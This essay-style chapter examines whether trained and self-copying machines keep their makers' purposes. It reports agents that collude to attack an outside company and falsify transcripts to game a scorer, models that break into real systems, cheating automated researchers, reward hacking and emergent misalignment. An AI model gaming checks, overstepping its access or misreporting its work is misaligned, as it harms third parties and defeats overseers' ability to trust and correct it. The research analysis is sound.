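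One of Bales's reasons is that the servants would have no desires of their own. Such a machine would vacuum only because a human wants a clean room and cook only because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself entirely to her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he likes. Hill thought she lacked self-respect. Bales thinks the machine would be worse off in this respect, because even the most servile person has some desires of her own.

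This reason doesn't cover every helpful machine. A machine that simply loved doing laundry wouldn't need to check what anyone else wanted. For that machine, Bales has to rely on his other reason, that its makers gave it this love to make it useful to them. He thinks that creating someone as a tool fails to respect them as an agent, and that this impairs their autonomy.

He also considers a more psychological account, Mele's suggestion that implanted desires threaten autonomy when the person has no practical way to shed them. People may be born with a few such desires, such as those for food and warmth, but they have many others that they can give up. A pure servant has no other desires that could lead it to question the implanted ones.

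Bales doubts that he would be any less autonomous if a god had designed him. He thinks makers can choose a being's goals and preserve its autonomy if they choose with its flourishing in mind and leave it plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue that flourishing. Diana's treatment of Ernie looks bad by this standard, since she created him to bring about something she wanted. But Ernie has a full human life with many desires of his own, so he is much better off than a servant.

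If Bales is right about willing servants, they fit the intent claim better than any other machines. They would gladly carry out human purposes all their lives, but they would do so because their makers deliberately gave them no other desires. His argument gives no reason to think that all machines must be like this, and he thinks we have strong reasons not to make any that are.

### What one developer hopes for

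Anthropic has to take a position on some of these questions because it tries to give its model Claude good values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the document's principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations.

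The company hopes that values from training can still be Claude's own. It reasons that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and it hopes that Claude's actions can express a coherent character that Claude endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's view, but it remains a hope rather than a finding about the model.

Endorsement is hard to test here. Hypnotised Beth would also say she loved hard work. Anthropic trains Claude on the document it hopes Claude will agree with, so Claude would probably express agreement whether or not it had reflected on the values independently. Anthropic accepts this and doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

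Anthropic also limits the freedom it wants Claude to have. It wants current models to be "broadly safe", by which it means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the document makes the company's legitimate decision-making processes the final authority. Businesses that use Claude in their products rank below the company, followed by individual users.

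The two aims are compatible, since a civil servant can have her own values while carrying out other people's policies. But Claude would not be fully autonomous if it could revise its values only in ways that Anthropic allowed. Anthropic presumably doesn't want Claude to be fully autonomous, at least for now.

### Would a truly autonomous machine be good?

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) follow Kant in arguing that to act autonomously is to act for reasons, and that anyone who does so must follow certain ethical principles. Holding your breath to stop the hiccups is an action because you do it for a reason, while hiccuping is not. Most people who worry about autonomous machines imagine that the machines would do whatever they liked, which Hooker and Kim think confuses autonomy with independence.

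The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent acts autonomously only if its reasons can explain what it does.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. If certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for every agent to whom they apply.
4. So an agent that acts for those reasons is choosing the action for everyone in the same position.
5. If its reasons would no longer make sense when everyone acted on them, they are incoherent, and it isn't acting autonomously.

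Suppose a machine lies whenever deceiving people is convenient. If everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies, so the machine would have no reason to tell them. The principle doesn't forbid all lies. The people who hid Anne Frank's family could lie to the Nazi police about where the family was, because they only wanted to avoid giving the hiding place away. They could still do that if everyone in their position lied and the police stopped believing them.

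Engineers can't get around the principle by writing very specific rules. Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren on trips that aren't emergencies, following a separate rule for each route and time of day. If every ambulance followed just one of these rules, other drivers would hardly notice. But the purpose of all the rules is to save time. If every ambulance used its siren for that purpose, drivers would ignore sirens, and sirens would no longer save time.

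Hooker and Kim use similar reasoning to defend a second principle, that an agent must not interfere with other agents' plans. A robot may still pull you out of the path of a car you haven't seen, because you planned to cross only if no car was coming.

It is doubtful that someone who judges that other people have the same reason must also choose that they act on it. A chess player can think that her opponent has as good a reason to take her queen as she has to take his, without choosing that he take it. A machine might similarly accept that everyone has a reason to lie when it is convenient, and hope that others don't find out. Kantians have replies, but the inference needs more support than Hooker and Kim give it.

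The principles also seem too weak to guarantee that a machine is good. Suppose the paper-clip machine thinks that everything in the universe, including itself, ought to become paper clips, and would be content if every other agent acted on the same view. Its goal makes sense even if everyone adopts it. Hooker and Kim would object that the machine interferes with people's plans, but the argument for the principle against such interference depends on the same doubtful step.

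If Hooker and Kim are right, truly autonomous machines wouldn't always do what their makers wanted. If a company wanted such a machine to deceive customers for convenience, the machine would refuse. The makers could avoid this by building a machine that was merely independent, but Hooker and Kim accept that such a machine could ignore any code of ethics that people programmed into it. It could harm people just as badly even if philosophers didn't count its behaviour as action.

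By Hooker and Kim's standard, few if any current systems are autonomous. They say that a neural network's output causes a robot's behaviour but isn't a reason for it, so to be autonomous the robot would also have to produce reasons that explained what it did and then test them. Language models can easily produce reasons, but it is much harder to establish whether those reasons explain what the models do.

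The historian Michael Bess is more pessimistic about controlling an autonomous machine. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, he argues that a rigidly constrained machine won't really be autonomous and will be less useful to us. An autonomous machine, however, will be able to revise whatever moral code we build in and will no doubt find ways around our controls. He concludes that we shouldn't create such machines until we are completely certain that they would be harmless.

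Bess is right that a machine able to revise its moral code might do so, but the ability alone doesn't give it a reason to. Most people could abandon their concern for their children if they worked at it, but they don't want to. Boden's account also allows for a position between Bess's two options, since a machine could be free to rethink some of its goals and not others.

Wheeler suggests that more autonomy might make machines safer. A self-driving car or a weapon might do less unintended harm if it could reflect on what its actions meant for the people around it and adjust its aims. He adds that this would help only if real understanding of people and empathy for them shaped the machine's life-plan. Parents try to instill such understanding and empathy in their children without any guarantee of success, but their children don't usually become more powerful than everyone else.

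## Do trained AI systems carry out what their makers intended?

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to breed virtual creatures that could move across the ground. Each creature was made of connected blocks, and a simple neural network controlled its joints. Sims's program scored the creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds and bred the next generation from the fastest. He hoped they would evolve limbs or slither like snakes, but they evolved into tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is a quick way to pick up speed. Some somersaulted to keep moving. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and many like it from researchers who work with evolving programs.

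Sims solved the problem by giving the creatures time to topple before the scoring began. Such fixes don't always work. When Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, he scored them by the height their centre of gravity reached, and some were motionless towers. He then scored them by how high they lifted the block that started closest to the ground. This produced a long pole with a heavy top, which kicked its foot into the air as it fell instead of jumping.

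Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how often this happens. But they think such programs probably surprise people most often because researchers selected for something other than what they meant to.

### What a score leaves out

The makers of a trained system can't write a formula for "walks well" or "gives honest answers", so they score it on something measurable, such as speed, the number of tests passed or a person's rating of an answer. This score usually rises when the makers get more of what they want. But training strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour that defeats its purpose, which researchers call *reward hacking*. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving their code, once had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg's repaired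 version passed by always returning an empty list, in which nothing is out of order.

A better test would have ruled that out. But even when a score measures exactly what the makers want, systems with different dispositions can get the same score, as in Dreyfus's story about the tanks. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers wanted simulated agents to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other item.

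Suppose the items arrive in the order apple, mushroom, apple, mushroom, and the mushrooms are poisonous. An agent that has learned about mushrooms chooses correctly all four times, and so does an agent that eats every other item, starting with the first. If the order is apple, apple, mushroom, mushroom, the first agent still chooses correctly all four times, but the second does so only twice.

The researchers fixed this by shuffling the order once they noticed the pattern. But nobody can notice every pattern in a large language model's training data. What the model does in a new situation therefore depends partly on which tendencies are easiest to strengthen, and that depends on what it has already learned.

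### From bad code to bank robbery

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* and later published the work in *Nature*. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it seems to depend on what the flawed answers suggest about whoever is giving them.

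Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one set or the other and tested them on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Incorrect answers in any of the areas made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

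It also happened in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the fine-tuning wasn't merely undoing that training. It happened in another model trained only by rewarding incorrect answers. A reward carries very little information, which suggests the model already contained something the reward could strengthen.

To find out what this was, Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable themes. They looked for features that had become more active after the fine-tuning. The one with the strongest effect on misalignment was a feature they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to the ordinary model's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity made the misalignment fade.

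A plausible explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. The bad car advice fits both the rule "give bad advice about cars" and the rule "answer as someone who doesn't care what happens to people". If the second rule is easier to strengthen, the model also takes on that character's other traits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four other models and found web pages about villains, domination and harmful schemes. Fine-tuning a model on those pages didn't reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers made from the same material did. Perhaps a model can learn about villains without answering like one until it is trained to.

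*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuning shifts a model towards a darker character and also damages its ability to keep different characters distinct. The change appears to be incomplete. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the misalignment is uneven across questions and that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that affected models can still refuse openly harmful requests.

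Misalignment was easy to repair in at least one case. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and completely suppressed the misalignment with 200 harmless examples. Preventing misalignment by explanation seems harder. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This failed to keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it later learned to cheat on coding problems.

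### Preferences that nobody specified

These researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers, but ordinary training may also leave a model with preferences its makers never chose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then repeated the question with the order reversed.

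They then looked for a *utility function*, a set of numbers that would account for all of a model's choices. Because a model doesn't always answer the same way, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root comes to 1, and the model should pick x with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73% of the time. No such numbers would fit well if a model often preferred a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes went round in a circle like this.

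Some of the preferences were ones no company would want. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to rank a future lower if it reversed one of their strong preferences. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect this of a rational agent, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

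Larger models from different companies had similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because their training text overlaps. If so, the preferences came from people, but nobody intended them. Probably no one who wrote that text believed that one Japanese life was worth ten American ones.

When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still only stating a preference, and it doesn't show whether the preference affects what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for something it preferred.

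The researchers first confirmed that the choices of seven models were coherent. They fitted a ranking of outcomes to some of each model's choices, and these rankings predicted the models' other choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in its own ranking. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

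The models were able to do better work, since the result won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard. They did worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with unsponsored work. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that the makers had probably trained the models to oppose. So the values the makers intended seem to have affected the work, while the unintended preferences didn't.

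This is good evidence against treating every coherent ranking as a set of goals. It isn't conclusive, because many of the outcomes concerned which group of people or animals the sponsor would save. An AI system could prefer one group and still work equally well for a sponsor that saves another, just as a conscientious translator who prefers cats to dogs can translate equally well for a dogs' charity.

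The coherence may also depend on the kind of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for amounts of money. If someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, $7 should make up for getting the pen instead of the mug, but the models' answers weren't consistent in this way. However, the questions were about a person's preferences, not the model's own.

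### The agents that wanted to pass

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. A large group of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not part of the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents recognized in their written reasoning that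 the attack went beyond their tasks, so they hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions.

METR's conclusion about motive is rightly tentative. METR relied partly on the agents' stated reasons for their behaviour, which may not be the real ones. It had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its data was also missing a small part of the activity of the agents being studied.

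The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The agents believed the scorer would read them to check whether each task had a proper solution, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

### Closing the gap

There is also evidence that makers can bring a system much closer to what they want. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner described agents that search for better ways to train other models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures in small models, including deception, reward hacking and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's opinion instead of sticking to the truth).

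Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score (0.3 / 0.4). Each failure had three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one test.

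The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts.

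This is strong evidence that makers can often reduce a departure from their intent when they can measure it. It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to measure. The tests are also only proxies, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The automated researchers tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by luck, so some of the agents working to fix reward hacking were reward hacking themselves. None of these attempts became a reported result.

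Developers also assess the risks of their own models in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. Developers can see far more than outsiders, but they have a stake in the result and can miss things. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that the company had told them were simulated. Anthropic says its earlier system cards had reported milder forms of the same behaviour, but its testing before release hadn't led it to expect anything this severe.

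In Anthropic's own simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is progress if the simulation is a good guide to real behavior, but Anthropic itself doubts that it is.

### A fault, a loophole or a goal?

When a system departs from its makers' intent, it may be malfunctioning, following the stated objective too literally, or pursuing a goal of its own. These are hard to tell apart by watching the system once. Researchers can learn more by changing something and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

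| What researchers do | If it is a malfunction | If it is a literal reading of the objective | If it is a goal of the system's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistaken belief or repair some damage | The behaviour stops | It continues | It continues |
| Make it clear to the system that the behaviour won't raise its score | It continues, perhaps erratically | It stops | It continues, even at a cost |
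| Block the usual way of doing it | It stops or becomes erratic | The system tries other ways to score | The system tries other ways to get the same result |

Anthropic ran tests of the first kind on its incidents. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which suggested an honest mistake. But at one point, when researchers edited the record to add strong signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when the researchers stated outright in the record that the system was real. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack once there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A mistaken assumption therefore explains more of what Opus 4.7 did than of what Mythos 5 did.

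Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's behavior in the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the assigned task and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no evidence of a goal beyond the task in any of the incidents. The effect of reminders fits this explanation. A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. A system with a secret goal might also stop when reminded, to avoid suspicion, but it's less clear why the reminder's effect would fade so quickly.

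Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Nobody rewarded the model for recommending bank robbery, so it wasn't following its objective literally. The behaviour may have reflected a real goal even though 200 harmless examples were enough to remove it. The dean who hypnotized Beth changed her goals easily too, and that doesn't mean she had none before. A more informative test would be whether a misaligned model would harm people even if it had to give up something else it had learned to seek.

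The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. If OpenAI was only testing them, and didn't use the scores to adjust their weights, the scores couldn't act as rewards. The agents would then fit the literal reading less well than they first seem to, and would be more like the robot on the bath mat, acting on a tendency left by earlier training. That tendency would be to seek high scores, which is more flexible than heading for white squares and closer to being a goal.

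Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. This is surprising if each wanted only its own passing score, though some believed they had already spoiled their chances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If training had rewarded agents for outwitting scorers, the makers would have taught them to do it without meaning to. Johnson could fairly say that the makers would still have played a part in the behaviour, by being reckless.

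On any of these explanations, the agents weren't doing what OpenAI intended, so we can't infer their purpose from its intentions. But that doesn't show the agents had goals of their own, because a malfunction has no purpose and exploiting a loophole is still a way of meeting an objective that people wrote. A goal would clearly be the system's own only if the system kept pursuing it even when this lowered its score and despite its makers' corrections. Neither METR nor Anthropic has reported finding such a goal.

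## Would machines that copy themselves keep their makers' purpose?

OpenAI could shut its agents down once it understood what they were doing. But machines that had copied themselves for a thousand generations might be far from anyone who could correct them. Defenders of the intent claim think this makes no difference, because a human decision started the copying and each machine gets its instructions from the one before.

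Samuel Butler was less confident. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were already helping to produce other machines. Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that he expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. At first he thought the machines would treat us kindly, since they would need us to feed and repair them. By 1872, in his novel *Erewhon*, he feared that they would live off us like parasites. He feared that people would keep making machines that were better at reproducing because they thought it was in their interest, and that this would lead to an outcome nobody had wanted.

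Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, told a Cambridge debating society about a machine that could make others like itself. Its descendants might vary slightly by accident, and those best at getting fuel would probably keep going longest. Marshall saw that this would be natural selection, even though the machines were not alive.

### A machine that can build itself

Neither man explained how a machine could build a copy of itself. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things people make with it, and that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the one it builds. This suggests each generation should be simpler than the last. It also seems to lead to an endless regress, since a machine with a complete description of itself would need a description of the description, and so on.

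Von Neumann had already found a way out, which he presented in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His machine has four parts:

- a *constructor*, which builds whatever a description specifies, using parts that float around it;
- a *copier*, which duplicates any description without following it;
- a *controller*, which runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the duplicate description into the new machine and releases it;
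- a *description* of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. The constructor follows it like a recipe, and the copier reproduces it mark by mark without interpreting it. Cells use their DNA in both ways.

Von Neumann also wanted such machines to do useful work, so he allowed for an extra part. The description could also specify, for example, a digger that collects copper for the makers. If a copying error damages the description of the constructor, the line will usually die out. But if the error affects only the digger, the machine and its descendants still reproduce, though the descendants dig up something else or nothing. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation that doesn't kill.

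*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter by Taylor and Dorin, points out that he didn't deal with fuel or energy and gave his machine no way to maintain itself. He also assumed a supply of ready-made parts, whereas a real machine on an asteroid would have to make its own insulation and computer chips out of rock. Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) is optimistic, as its title suggests, but *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that no machine could complete this whole chain of manufacturing by itself. Some designs avoid the problem by using "vitamins", parts that the machine can't make and somebody has to supply. A machine that needs vitamins is easier to control, because its makers can stop sending them.

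### How many errors can a line survive?

Suppose the copier gets each symbol of the description wrong with probability *u*, and the description has *L* symbols. If the errors are independent, the probability that a copy is identical to its original, or *copying fidelity*, is

Q = (1 − u)^L

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated when an original design survives competition from altered copies of itself. If the original leaves σ offspring for every one that an altered design leaves, and a fraction Q of the original's offspring are exact copies, then it leaves Qσ exact copies for every one offspring of an altered machine. The original persists if Qσ is more than 1, but if Qσ is less than 1, its share of the population shrinks each generation until it disappears.

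The table shows what happens with a description of 1,000,000 symbols and an advantage of 2.

| Error rate per symbol | Copying fidelity Q | Q × 2 | Chance that a single lineage is unaltered after 1,000 copyings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.37 | 0.74 | Practically none |
| 0.000000001 | 0.999 | 1.998 | 37% |

At the higher error rate, the original design is lost. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes how, in Eigen's model, the population then drifts among the other possible designs instead of settling on one. An advantage of 3 would have saved the original, since 3 × 0.37 is about 1.1.

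At the lower rate, the original's share of the population in this model settles at (Qσ − 1)/(σ − 1), or about 99.8%. A single lineage has only a 37% chance of staying unaltered for 1,000 copyings, but altered machines leave half as many offspring, so most of the machines around after a thousand generations come from lineages that happened to be copied without errors.

Both error rates are realistic for living things. *Viruses in astrobiology* gives error rates of one in 10,000 to one in a million for RNA viruses, and one in a billion to one in ten billion for bacteria. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that cells get their low rates partly by proofreading. The machinery that copies DNA makes about one mistake in 100,000, and proofreading and repair then remove at least 99% of these mistakes.

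Engineers could make copying more reliable by having the machine store its description three times, in ones and zeros, and go by the majority whenever the three versions disagree. An error then gets through only if at least two versions are wrong at the same place. The probability of that is about 3u², where u is the chance that any one version is wrong there. If u is one in a million, 3u² is three in a trillion, and a lineage would have a 99.7% chance of being unaltered after 1,000 copyings.

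In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann pointed out a difficulty with this kind of checking. An engineer can always build a second machine to catch the first one's mistakes, but then nothing catches the second one's mistakes, and a third machine would go unchecked too. A checker can still be useful without being perfect, because its failures do harm only when there is also a mistake to catch. The greater danger is an error in the checker's description, since every later copy would inherit the faulty checker.

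Eigen's condition also offers limited protection, because selection preserves the original design only when altered machines reproduce more slowly. A machine that has lost its digger might reproduce just as fast, in which case selection would not preserve the digger. It might well reproduce faster, because it no longer spends time digging copper. Suppose the machines that still dig double in number every year and the idle ones quadruple. If there is one idle machine for every million that dig, the ratio of idle to digging machines doubles each year, and there are about as many idle machines as digging ones after twenty years.

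Error-checking would then have to stop nearly every such mutation. Majority voting leaves a chance of about three in a million that a copy contains an error. If a billion machines each make one copy, about 3,000 of the copies would still be altered, although most of the alterations would probably have no effect or be fatal.

### Copies that carry no blueprint

It would be safer not to give the machines a description at all. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses the *broadcast architecture*, in which machines carry out instructions as they arrive from a transmitter. The book compares this with how a cell makes proteins using chemical messages from its nucleus. In one experiment, researchers blocked the messages for a single protein and cut its production by 98%. Similarly, the makers of a broadcast machine could stop it from reproducing by switching off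 the transmitter.

Errors in the description can't build up from one generation to the next, because every machine gets its instructions from the same master version. The makers can also send new instructions if they change their minds, which they couldn't do with a machine that carried its own blueprint and had no receiver. This is the best case for the intent claim, because the thousandth machine would be under human direction as much as the first.

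But it would be under the makers' direction only as long as they controlled the transmitter. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, the robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but they lack the formula for the living material. When they rebel and surround the factory, the document containing the formula is the only thing the humans have to bargain with. Real machines might not need to steal such a document, since any machine with enough memory could record what it received. Distance is also a problem, because a machine five light years away would have to wait at least ten years for an answer to a question.

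Freitas and Merkle also consider building in a switch that stops a machine from reproducing under certain conditions. Plant breeders have tried something similar to keep modified genes from spreading to nearby fields, with limited success. If the machines carry a blueprint, the switch has to be part of it, and copying errors can break the switch. A machine with a broken switch goes on reproducing when the others stop, so its descendants may eventually be the only ones left.

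### Parasites

In at least one case, selection among self-copying programs has interfered with the task their programmer set. Around 1960, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli let patterns of numbers copy themselves in a computer's memory. When two patterns collided at the same place, a simple game between them decided which one got it. *From Idea to Reality* reports that in several runs the patterns got better at the game. But in at least one run, a parasite evolved and disrupted its host's further improvement.

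Around 1990, Tom Ray built a system called Tierra. He began with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and he deliberately made the copying slightly unreliable. Before long, programs of only 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites couldn't reproduce alone, but because they were short, copying them took less time. Then programs evolved that the parasites couldn't use, and later some programs evolved that exploited the parasites.

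Ray didn't write the parasites, but they hardly disappointed him, since he had built Tierra to see what would evolve. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, Taylor and Dorin distinguish people who want their machines to evolve new abilities from people who want them to manufacture things reliably and so regard evolution as a danger. A mutation that pleased one maker could ruin another's factory. Even though Ray's experiment was meant to produce surprises, none of a parasite's 45 instructions was there for that purpose.

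### Across the galaxy

The longest chains of copying anyone has seriously discussed involve probes spreading from star to star. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that we are probably alone in the galaxy, because otherwise somebody would have reached us by now. The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument with self-copying probes, each of which would fly to a star, build more probes from local materials and send them on. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread throughout the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, and Tipler thought nothing could stop them once they had started.

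For this to work, the probes must keep following their program for a very long time. If stars are five light years apart, the program is copied about 20,000 times as a lineage crosses 100,000 light years. A program of a million symbols, copied with one error per billion symbols, has about two chances in a billion of arriving unaltered. If the probes use majority voting with an error rate of three in a trillion, the chance rises to about 94%. So the problem of keeping the software intact looks solvable.

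Axel Kowald, who works on ageing, thinks hardware errors are a more serious problem than software errors. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, starts from a concern about living cells. Ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins, are partly made of proteins themselves, so an inaccurate ribosome makes even less accurate ribosomes. Similarly, a probe with slightly worn tools will cut and weld the next probe's tools slightly less accurately, even if the software doesn't change.

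Kowald illustrates it with a simple model. A probe's condition S starts at 1 and falls by 5% in each generation:

S(n) = 0.95^n

As its condition gets worse, a probe takes longer to build the next one. The time in years is

T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)

This gives 500 years in the first generation, about 1,600 in the twentieth and about 15,000 in the fortieth. By the forty-fifth generation, S has fallen below 0.1 and the probes can no longer reproduce. With five light years between stars, they never get as far as 225 light years from home.

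This model makes breakdown inevitable, because the condition worsens with every copy and never recovers. Kowald acknowledges that a sufficiently accurate probe would avoid this problem, just as the ribosomes in living cells are accurate enough for their error rate to level off. He argues that nobody would want to build one, because extra accuracy makes a probe bigger and slower to reproduce, and no engineer with a finite lifespan cares much about what happens 40,000 years from now. But this would have to be true of every civilization that builds probes, since one civilization of patient engineers would be enough to fill the galaxy.

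Kowald assumes that the probes, unlike colonists, "will never change their minds or question their mission". If he is right, they will follow their makers' instructions until they stop working. Even the breakdown does not go against the makers' wishes, since on his account the makers only wanted to explore nearby stars.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman didn't expect probes to follow their makers' instructions so reliably. In a 1983 reply to Tipler, they warned that self-copying probes could in principle consume the galaxy, and concluded that any prudent civilization would refuse to build them and try to stop others from doing so. If a 1,000-tonne probe and its descendants doubled in number each generation, they would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way after about 117 generations, although in practice they would run out of reachable material long before that.

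Sagan and Newman therefore took Tipler's claim that nobody could stop the probes as a reason nobody would launch them. Like Kowald's, their argument works only if every civilization makes the same choice. Ellery says the dispute between Sagan and Tipler ended with no clear winner. We haven't found any probes, but there may never have been any, so we can't infer much from this about whether they would keep their purpose.

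### Keeping the code, the behaviour and the purpose

A lineage can lose its exact code and go on behaving as before. Some copying errors make no difference, as when a misprint in a recipe changes "large pan" to "big pan". *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* extends Eigen's condition to such cases. If λ is the share of errors that are harmless, and q is the probability of copying a symbol correctly, the longest description whose behaviour can persist has

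N = ln(1/σ) / ln(q + (1 − q)λ)

symbols. With an advantage of 2 and one error per million symbols, the limit is about 690,000 symbols if every error does harm and about 1.4 million if half of them are harmless. The million-symbol machine that Eigen's condition ruled out could therefore keep its behaviour while its original text disappeared. The paper's calculations show only a limited gain for plausible values of λ, however.

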